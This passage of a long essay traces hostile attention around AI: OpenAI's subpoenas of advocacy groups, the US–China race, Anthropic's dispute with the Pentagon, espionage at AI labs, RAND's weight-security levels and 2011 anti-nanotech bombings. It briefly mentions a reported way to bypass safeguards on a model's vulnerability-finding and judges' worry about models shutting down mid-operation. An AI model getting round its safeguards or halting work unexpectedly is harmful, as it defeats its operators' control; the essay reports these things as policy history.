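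Encode, formerly Encode Justice, received a subpoena early that month. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047, received another in his own name (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*). Calvin said a sheriff's deputy brought it to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. On 19 August a man with legal papers knocked at the home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. The group had published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on OpenAI's history (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*).

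OpenAI wanted to know who funded the groups, and asked for all their communications that mentioned Musk, Meta or Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. OpenAI also asked The Midas Project for everything the group had exchanged with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. Calvin said OpenAI had asked him for his private communications about SB 53, including messages to legislators and college students. Early reports made the demands sound as if they covered only links to Musk and Meta, as the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI #15*.

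Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side early in the lawsuit, and that OpenAI wanted to find out whether competitors were backing its critics. He added that using a sheriff to deliver a subpoena was standard procedure. His suspicion had some basis, since Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case, and Musk owned a rival AI company and had paid for AI safety research before. But the other six groups had no part in the lawsuit. Encode, The Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation, a local charity that had led a petition against OpenAI's restructuring, all denied taking money from Musk. Johnston told reporters that he would have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him. The Midas Project had criticised Musk's company even more harshly than it had criticised OpenAI.

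When Calvin described this publicly in October, some OpenAI employees also objected to the company's actions. Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, wrote that he might be risking his career by commenting, and that "this doesn't seem great". He warned that the company should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

Calvin said he had formally refused to hand over his private messages and OpenAI never replied. He also pointed out that a magistrate judge had criticised how the company gathered evidence more broadly in the Musk case. OpenAI completed its restructuring later that month. The 2026 verdict was based on timing and did not settle whether the subpoenas were justified.

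Asking Encode about its funding and any contact with Musk was ordinary litigation, but demanding Calvin's private messages to legislators about a pending bill was not, because those messages had little to do with whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. A subpoena is legally binding, and answering one is expensive for an organisation with a single employee. The Midas Project also said that insurers had refused to cover it because of the news about its subpoena. These broader demands fit the definition of hostile attention whatever OpenAI intended, since they were coercive and likely to intimidate. Lawyers often ask for far more than they need and expect to negotiate, so the demands alone don't prove that OpenAI planned to silence anyone. But OpenAI didn't pursue Calvin's messages after he refused to provide them, which makes it harder to believe that its case depended on them.

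Encode and The Midas Project were trying to change what OpenAI could legally do, and so was the San Francisco Foundation, which was not an AI safety group. These groups did not become targets simply by warning that AI could end humanity, since Yudkowsky had been predicting extinction for two decades without receiving anything like a subpoena from an AI company.

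## The US–China race and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Advocates who wanted the state to restrain AI companies risked persuading it to compete with them. Landau-Taylor predicted this outcome in January 2025. He argued that if the advocates convinced Washington that AI was the key to humanity's future and too dangerous for private companies, it would fund and organise the research for military purposes rather than regulate it to a halt. He thought it had done the same with every powerful technology of the past hundred years. He expected the same researchers to end up in military labs, still talking about safety.

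His history is a little too simple. The United States did develop biological weapons, but President Nixon ended the offensive programme in 1969, so a government can give up a weapon it has learned to make. This is little reassurance to anyone who thinks the first superintelligence could be fatal, because the programme had run for more than 25 years by then.

The prediction also combines two claims, that the American government would race to build AI and that it would do so because of warnings about AI.

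### The reasons governments gave

China made AI a national priority in July 2017, when its cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan set a target of a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by then, about $150 billion at the time. It described AI as a new focus of international competition and predicted benefits for the economy, public services and national defence. It also called for laws, ethical standards and "controllable" development, but the possibility of superintelligence was not part of its argument.

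DeepMind's program AlphaGo helped get the Chinese government's attention. In March 2016 it beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go, a board game that originated in China. Two professors who had advised on the plan told The New York Times that the match was a kind of "Sputnik moment" for Chinese officials. The safety field is partly, if remotely, responsible for this, because DeepMind's founders met their first big investor through the Singularity Summit. But it was AlphaGo's win that impressed officials, and they did not need anyone's warnings to understand what it meant.

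On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The department said China could use them to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. ChatGPT came out at the end of November, so the second wave of attention cannot explain the controls.

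Some people inside and outside effective altruism nevertheless trace them to the AI safety field. They can point to CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy paid to launch. Its researchers showed how heavily China depended on foreign chip-making equipment, and several joined the Biden administration. Jason Matheny, its founding director, had studied existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute and worked on technology policy in the White House until 2022.

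On the other hand, the first Trump administration had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, urged the government to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chip-making. Matheny also sat on that commission, so its influence is hard to separate from the field's. The field's money probably paid for some of the expertise behind the controls, but enough officials worried about China's army that Washington would probably have adopted similar controls without that money.

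Leopold Aschenbrenner openly combined concern about safety with a call to race China. He had helped run FTX's Future Fund, then worked on safety at OpenAI until the company fired him in April 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and that superintelligence would soon follow. He thought superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, and that the United States therefore had to stay ahead of China and guard its labs against spies. He expected the government to start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

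Aschenbrenner took the danger of losing control seriously, and he believed that a comfortable American lead would leave time to deal with it. The 2013 racing model partly supports this belief. But any Chinese official who believed the essay would have had the same reason to hurry. People close to power also read the essay, including Ivanka Trump, who recommended it online that September while her father was running for president.

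In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made a similar proposal its first recommendation. It called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and dedicated to "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". The commission had accepted the safety field's claims about AI's power but left out its warnings about the danger. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, objected that nobody knew how to control such a system.

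The Trump administration gave more conventional reasons for its AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose title begins *Winning the Race*. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Most of the measures, such as faster permits for data centres, promote growth, though a few support research on controlling AI and tests of frontier models for security risks. That November Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The mission is meant to speed up scientific research by using AI with the national laboratories' data and computers, not to build superintelligence.

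China responded in October 2026 by proposing its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

| Document | Main reasons given | Part played by AGI or superintelligence |
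| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese AI plan, 2017 | Growth, competition, national defence | None in the argument |
| US chip controls, 2022 | Chinese weapons and human rights abuses | None in the argument |
| Aschenbrenner's essay, 2024 | Military advantage, time for safety work | Central |
| US commission's proposal, 2024 | Reaching AGI before China | Central |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | Economic and military dominance | None in the argument |
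| Chinese draft controls, 2026 | Preventing misuse, among other aims | Not among the reported aims |

Only the private essay and the advisory recommendation depend on superintelligence. The governments gave reasons they might have given for aircraft or steel. Officials don't always state their real motives, but these ordinary reasons were strong enough on their own to start a race.

### Anthropic's two limits

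Landau-Taylor's prediction about safety researchers working for the military came closest to the truth at Anthropic. American intelligence and defence agencies had used its AI model, Claude, since 2024. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that he believes in the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. He said Anthropic had been the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks. It had also given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to keep Claude from firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and it supported strong chip controls.

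The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, seemed pleased with Anthropic. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts that the department gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department also awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

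Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, limits that had little to do with extinction. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and Amodei argued that AI could assemble them into a complete picture of anyone's life, which the law had not anticipated. He thought autonomous weapons might prove vital, but he considered current AI too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human.

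In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract, under a heading about replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, kept exchanging polite emails and draft wording while the press reported on the disagreement.

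The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The two sides therefore differed little in practice and were mainly arguing about who should decide. Defending the Pentagon's position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that an army faces operational uncertainty if a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful military uses. The concern is reasonable, but it would justify buying from another company, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch.

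### The penalties

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and told him that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that Amodei said the government had never applied to an American company, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security. He publicly refused on 26 February.

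The next afternoon, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its products. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to replace them, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade anyone doing business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'".

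OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon that day. In an angry message to his staff, Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" and said the government disliked Anthropic partly because it had supported AI regulation and had not supported Trump. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, published after the message leaked, Amodei (2026) apologised for its tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. He also said that the department's formal letter was much narrower than Hegseth's post and did not affect most customers.

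Even so, more than 100 companies contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if all the measures stood.

The Pentagon threatened to cut Anthropic off from thousands of other companies unless it changed its terms. That was coercion, whereas refusing to buy from Anthropic would have been an ordinary commercial decision. The threat therefore fits the definition of hostile attention, whatever the courts finally decide about its legality.

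### Why the courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Main ruling in 2026 | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2 to 1, 25 September |
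| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. The government's only justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. By the time of the ruling, neither side disputed that Anthropic could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The government argued instead that it could not trust the company.

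Lin thought the officials' behaviour did not fit this argument either. People do not normally pursue a deal with someone they believe to be a saboteur, but on 4 March, two days after writing the memo, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here". In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills.

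The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion. The majority found that the 2018 law doesn't require bad intentions, since the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The judges accepted that Anthropic has good motives, but the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic shapes each version's behaviour through training. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

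Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words in the law, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deliberate and deceptive subversion. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that the Pentagon could use the majority's interpretation to threaten whichever company replaced Anthropic.

Her reading seems more natural to a layperson. Every AI company shapes its models through training, so the majority's argument about new versions could apply to any of them. Anthropic differed in that it had told the customer in advance what it would not allow.

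On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by late November. Morse thinks it will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider federal ban and the boycott by contractors.

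### Principles, importance or publicity

The two courts disagreed about whether Anthropic suffered for its views or for refusing a contract term. There is good evidence for both explanations. Hegseth made the designation conditional on one term, which suggests that Anthropic could have avoided it by giving in quietly. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints an April order in which all three appeals judges, including Henderson, called the company's refusal the impetus for Hegseth's decision. The department had also made the demand before the dispute became public, and the January policy applied to every AI supplier.

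The refusal is a weaker explanation for the breadth of the penalties. Anthropic had imposed stricter limits for two years while the department praised its work, and nobody there recorded any concern about a supply-chain risk until newspapers covered the story. A ban on all business with military contractors would not make Pentagon software safer. The posts by Trump and Hegseth read as though both men felt publicly defied.

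It seems most likely that the Pentagon made its demand because Claude was useful, that Anthropic refused on principle, and that the public argument made the punishment much worse. Google is a rough comparison. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, it decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage, and the Pentagon did not blacklist it. But Google's software mattered less to the military then than Claude did in 2026, and different people were in charge.

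Hegseth used effective altruism's reputation as a convenient insult, but nothing in the court record suggests that he would have accepted the same limits from a company with no links to the movement. He also would have wanted nothing from a safety-minded company with a weak model.

### Signs of caution

Governments have also restrained AI and begun to talk about its dangers. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, officials worried about a possible way to bypass the safeguards meant to keep Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow but disabled both models for all customers. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after the company agreed to security commitments, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls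 on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports.

The US government took two of the country's best models off the market for nearly three weeks, so it was probably not concerned only with winning the race. The dispute with Anthropic may have made officials more willing to act, though there is no direct evidence of this. Either way, they were responding to what the model could do, and they did not give the field's older warnings about extinction as their reason.

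China and the United States held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). On 11 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries had launched the dialogue, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

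The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had started calling the whole technology "super intelligence". American officials who use the phrase may therefore mean any kind of AI, not only superintelligence.

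According to the same article, the agreement followed weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics, so public warnings may have contributed to it. The agreement commits neither country to build less. Within three weeks, China proposed its export controls and Trump announced an AI task force. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) expected competition to continue despite the shared risk.

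Landau-Taylor was right that the American government would not halt AI and that its military would want it. So far, he has been wrong that the government would take over the research, which private companies still do. He also assumed that officials who came to believe in AI's power would respond only by racing. By late 2026 the government had promoted the industry, punished Anthropic for limiting military use of its models, briefly restricted the company's best models, and discussed AI's risks with China. Most of this followed from how capable AI had become. The most likely exception is the talks with China, a small step towards the cooperation Tomasik had called for in 2013.

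## Break-ins and spying at AI companies

A country or company that has fallen behind in AI can try to steal what its rivals know. The Singularity Institute had little worth stealing except the money it lost in 2009, but by 2023 the leading labs had chip designs, software and model weights that would save a competitor a lot of work. In the best-documented cases, the thieves and suspected spies went after technology or company plans, and nothing suggests they were interested in warnings of extinction.

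### A hacker in OpenAI's forum

Early in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its AI, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (The Star, 2024), a reprint of the New York Times report that revealed the break-in that July.

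In April 2023, OpenAI's executives told employees and the board about the break-in. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024) explains that they kept the news from the public because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They did not think the hacker had links to a foreign government and, according to Fortune (2024), did not alert the FBI. It was convenient for OpenAI to conclude that no foreign government was involved. A lone hacker can sell secrets to a government, and the FBI is better placed than OpenAI to identify the hacker.

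Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, responded with a memo to the board arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. He later called his dismissal political, while OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to it.

For more than a year, outsiders assessing OpenAI's security could not consider the break-in because they did not know about it. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required companies to report the theft of model weights, but probably not an intrusion like this one, in which the hacker took only ideas.

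### The Google engineer

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had taken thousands of pages of confidential documents to build a start-up in China, according to The Hacker News' *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted for Stealing AI Secrets for China Startup*. Economic espionage is the more serious charge, because prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

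Prosecutors had first indicted Ding in March 2024. In February 2025 they added charges covering seven categories of trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice. These included the design of Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Ding told potential investors that he could build one by copying and modifying Google's technology. He moved the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, according to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026).

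Ding began copying files in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT and ten months before the open letter calling for a pause, so the second wave of attention cannot have given him the idea. He wanted the technology for training large models, which is valuable to anyone who wants to sell AI, whether or not they have thought about its dangers. An expert whom GZERO Media quoted after Ding's arrest said that China is thought to lag in chips and, according to its own leading scientists, in AI algorithms.

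Axios expects more such cases as the United States and China compete, and compares them to earlier thefts from semiconductor companies. The comparison is useful here because spies targeted those companies even though no one had been telling the public that semiconductors might wipe out humanity.

### Phishing of AI experts

In May 2024 the security company Proofpoint described a small phishing campaign in which attackers sent emails about an AI tool to trick recipients into installing spyware. Proofpoint found fewer than ten targets, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation, which it did not name. It thought the attackers probably wanted unpublished information about generative AI. It could not identify them with certainty, but it noted that the emails coincided with reports that the US government planned to restrict China's access to the technology.

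That October OpenAI reported that a group it suspected of being based in China had sent similar emails to its employees. The company said its defences had kept the emails out of corporate inboxes.

If Proofpoint was right about the motive, the rivalry between the two governments had made the experts more attractive targets, because a country that cannot buy a technology has more reason to steal it. The attackers chose people who knew how the models worked, and there is no sign that they chose anyone for their opinions about risk.

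### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a small audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company used its own models to study the device and work out who had planted it, and referred the matter to the FBI. On 9 October, agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, and the company dismissed him.

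According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, and Alfozan was not authorised to attend those meetings. Prosecutors charged him only with intercepting or trying to intercept spoken communications. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's coverage.

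Officials immediately described the case as an attack on national security. FBI director Kash Patel said the recorder was meant to capture discussions of "super intelligence technology", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. But the government has not charged Alfozan with espionage. As of October, it had not said whether he acted alone or for another country, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). Tucker's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026) points out that the original complaint did not explain what he wanted the recordings for.

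Prosecutors have since also alleged that Alfozan often exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join a new AI venture in the kingdom. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors take as agreement. He also said he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). He had booked a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, when his parental leave was due to start.

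After Alfozan's arrest, his wife and baby left the country. Prosecutors said a Saudi military official had booked their tickets. Alfozan's lawyer replied that the official was a relative by marriage, and that Alfozan's wife had left because of her visa and planned to return to support him.

In November the defence asked for Alfozan's release. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that, according to the defence, prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors answered that their investigation was not finished. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse set bail at $1 million. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that Tse cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government.

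The next day prosecutors asked the court to send Alfozan back to jail. They said investigators had found dozens of recordings, including one of a meeting with representatives of a foreign government and many that might contain trade secrets, along with transcripts he had sorted by date and subject (Focal News, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 2026). The court scheduled a hearing for 3 December (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*).

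If the allegations about the recordings are true, Alfozan spied on his employer, but they don't establish for whom. An engineer who expected to join a rival venture might want the same information as a foreign agent, and Ding's case shows that one person can be both. The messages that prosecutors have described concern jobs and AI projects. Prosecutors also say he used an internal tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers, which suggests he was interested in the company's business with Saudi Arabia. Neither the messages nor his alleged use of the tool concerned AI safety.

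### What OpenAI changed

Employees had been warning OpenAI's leaders about security since before ChatGPT, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report citing five people familiar with the matter. Some came to think management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

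One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones they did not work on. The repository was so large and confusing that it may have put off some intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material, so the confusion no longer offers much protection. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the main one does not contain its model weights.

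In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive at OpenAI, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security. This was weeks before anyone found the recorder, so the discovery cannot have prompted the move. OpenAI has also restricted access to sensitive research. It told Reuters that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protecting itself.

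DePue's remark describes the same problem as the 2013 racing model, in which companies give up precautions to compete, and here the precaution is security. A theft could also make the race more dangerous, because stolen designs would shorten the leading company's lead and leave it less room to be careful.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the think tank RAND, is the most detailed public study of how to protect model weights. They identified 38 ways to steal weights and estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. They also defined five security levels, each of which should probably stop one class of attacker and all the weaker ones.

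| Security level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
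| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Each level adds defences to the one below. Much of the advice is to keep the weights in fewer places and give fewer people access to them. Companies could start on that immediately, but the highest level would be harder to reach. SecurityWeek notes that the study expresses doubt that current methods could secure advanced models that have to interact with the internet.

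Outsiders can't easily tell which level the labs have reached, because a company that published the details of its defences would be helping attackers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later report that applies the same approach to research ideas, says most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures needed for the lower levels. That guess leaves open whether any lab could resist a determined state. The account of OpenAI's repository suggests that at least one leading lab still had basic security work to do in 2026.

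The later report also better matches what has happened. We don't know of anyone taking model weights in any of these cases. The forum hacker took design details, Ding took plans for chips and software, and the recorder at OpenAI could have picked up conversation. RAND warns that ideas are harder to guard than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads. Some can leak in a brief conversation or from a glimpse of a screen.

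A rival may be able to imitate a model without breaking in. In a 2026 memo, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly Chinese groups of questioning American models on a huge scale and using the answers to train cheaper imitations, according to an Axios report quoted by the blogger Currier. Because the companies sell access to their models, they cannot prevent this by securing the weights alone.

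### Safety researchers as targets

There are few public cases of spies or hackers targeting safety researchers or policy staff because of their own work. Perhaps the nearest is a campaign that Proofpoint described in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-backed group impersonated the chair of a congressional committee on China to approach American officials, think tanks and academics. But the group was interested in trade and economic policy, not AI safety.

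This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Even a frontier lab, which has a security team, may take days or months to discover a spy, and a non-profit with ten employees might never notice that someone had copied its email. A government could have good reasons to read that email, since some of these groups advise legislators on export controls and test unreleased models. The known cases don't support the view that attention made the field itself a target, though attacks like these would if they came to light.

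The AI safety field has also helped defend the labs. Matheny, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute, co-wrote the interim version of the RAND study in 2023, and Aschenbrenner worried about theft partly for the sake of safety work. A few spies may have learned from public warnings that AI was worth stealing, but Google's and OpenAI's products had already made that clear.

### What secrecy protects, and from whom

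Secrecy can still protect a company that has hundreds of millions of users and is too well known to rely on obscurity. Everyone in the industry knows roughly how to build a large language model, but weights and unpublished methods are still worth stealing because rivals don't have them. Fermi's unpublished measurement of carbon was valuable in the same way, long after physicists everywhere knew about chain reactions.

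Secrecy hinders safety research. Mechanistic interpretability requires access to a model's weights, and RAND advises giving fewer people that access. Researchers outside the labs can study models with published weights, but their findings may not apply to the most capable systems. Protecting ideas could hinder safety research even more. If Yudkowsky was even partly right in 2013 about how much safety research overlaps with building AI, a lab that keeps its methods secret will also have to withhold some of its safety findings.

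Secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment, as it did for OpenAI between April 2023 and July 2024. The need to protect weights from theft does not justify hiding a break-in after the company has dealt with it. A lab could tell a regulator what happened without publishing anything that would help another intruder.

Some outsiders already work under such terms. The British institute tests frontier models by agreement with the companies, and its staff can handle confidential material. Most university researchers have no such agreement, so they depend on whatever access companies choose to sell or give them.

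## Violence and threats linked to fears of AI

The spies and thieves who targeted AI companies showed no interest in whether AI could end humanity, but a few violent people have taken warnings of that kind very seriously. An early case concerned nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules.

### The letter bombs in Mexico

On 8 August 2011, Armando Herrera Corral, a computer scientist at the Monterrey Institute of Technology in Mexico City, received a parcel that supposedly contained an award. The parcel made him a little nervous, so he asked a colleague, Alejandro Aceves López, to open it. *Armed resistance* (Phillips, 2012) reports that the bomb inside pierced one of Aceves's lungs, burned Herrera's legs and burst Herrera's eardrum.

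The next day a group calling itself Individuals Tending Towards Savagery (ITS) claimed responsibility in a 5,500-word tirade against nanotechnology, and listed five more of the institute's researchers as targets. ITS had already claimed two bombs aimed at an engineering professor that spring, one of which wounded a security guard. In December ITS injured a teacher at another university.

One of ITS's stated fears was "grey goo", a scenario in which tiny machines copy themselves out of control and destroy the world. According to Gizmodo's *Terrorists attack nanotechnology labs with bombs*, ITS named the Americans Eric Drexler and Bill Joy as sources of its beliefs. Drexler had introduced grey goo in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, and Joy, a computer scientist, had warned in a famous magazine essay in 2000 that new technologies might wipe out humanity.

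This is close to the fear of runaway AI, and ITS even imagined the nanomachines as intelligent. Phillips cites a review of 22 surveys from 2002 to 2009 in which, on average, more than 51% of respondents said they knew "nothing at all" about nanotechnology. Public ignorance did not protect the researchers, because the bombers had found the material themselves. Their statements referred to English-language texts that had probably never appeared in Spanish.

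Drexler had tried to correct the idea long before the bombings. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that talk of runaway machines had spread fear and hampered rational debate. He and a colleague had just published a paper arguing that machines that do not copy themselves would manufacture things more simply and efficiently. ITS was still citing him on the danger of runaway machines seven years later.

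Grey goo was probably not the main motive. ITS blamed technology and civilisation as a whole, and it also sent an incendiary device to Greenpeace Mexico, which it considered too soft. Its main inspiration was Ted Kaczynski, the American "Unabomber", who attacked scientists and others with bombs from 1978 to the mid-1990s. Phillips points to Mexico's heavy investment in nanotechnology, news reports of looming climate disaster, and drug wars that had killed about 55,000 people in the country since 2006. An article quoted in Corneliussen's *Unabomber copycat bomb injures Mexican scientists* attributed the attacks to "personal pathology" as much as politics, and raised the possibility that one person was posing as a group. ITS later claimed several murders that investigators attributed to other people, so its statements are poor evidence even of what it did.

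The bombings also started an argument over blame. The ETC Group, a small Canadian non-profit, wanted a moratorium on nanotechnology research and had written about grey goo. Some Mexican researchers said the group was stoking fear. Beatriz Xoconostle Cázares, a biotechnologist whose laboratory arsonists had attacked, did not hold ETC responsible but worried that extremists would use its arguments. ETC's Latin America director, Silvia Ribeiro, condemned the violence and told Phillips the attacks were "benefiting the development of nanotechnology" because they forced people to choose between nanotechnology and bombs.

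Universities introduced bag searches and identity checks, and at least ten campuses received bomb threats, but the number of students in Mexican nanotechnology programmes rose from 500 in 2011 to 800 in 2012. Herrera's brother Gerardo, a physicist, thought scientists should answer the public's fears directly. He gave the example of CERN, the European physics laboratory, where senior physicists had replied to thousands of emails from people who thought its new collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

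### The 2012 argument on LessWrong

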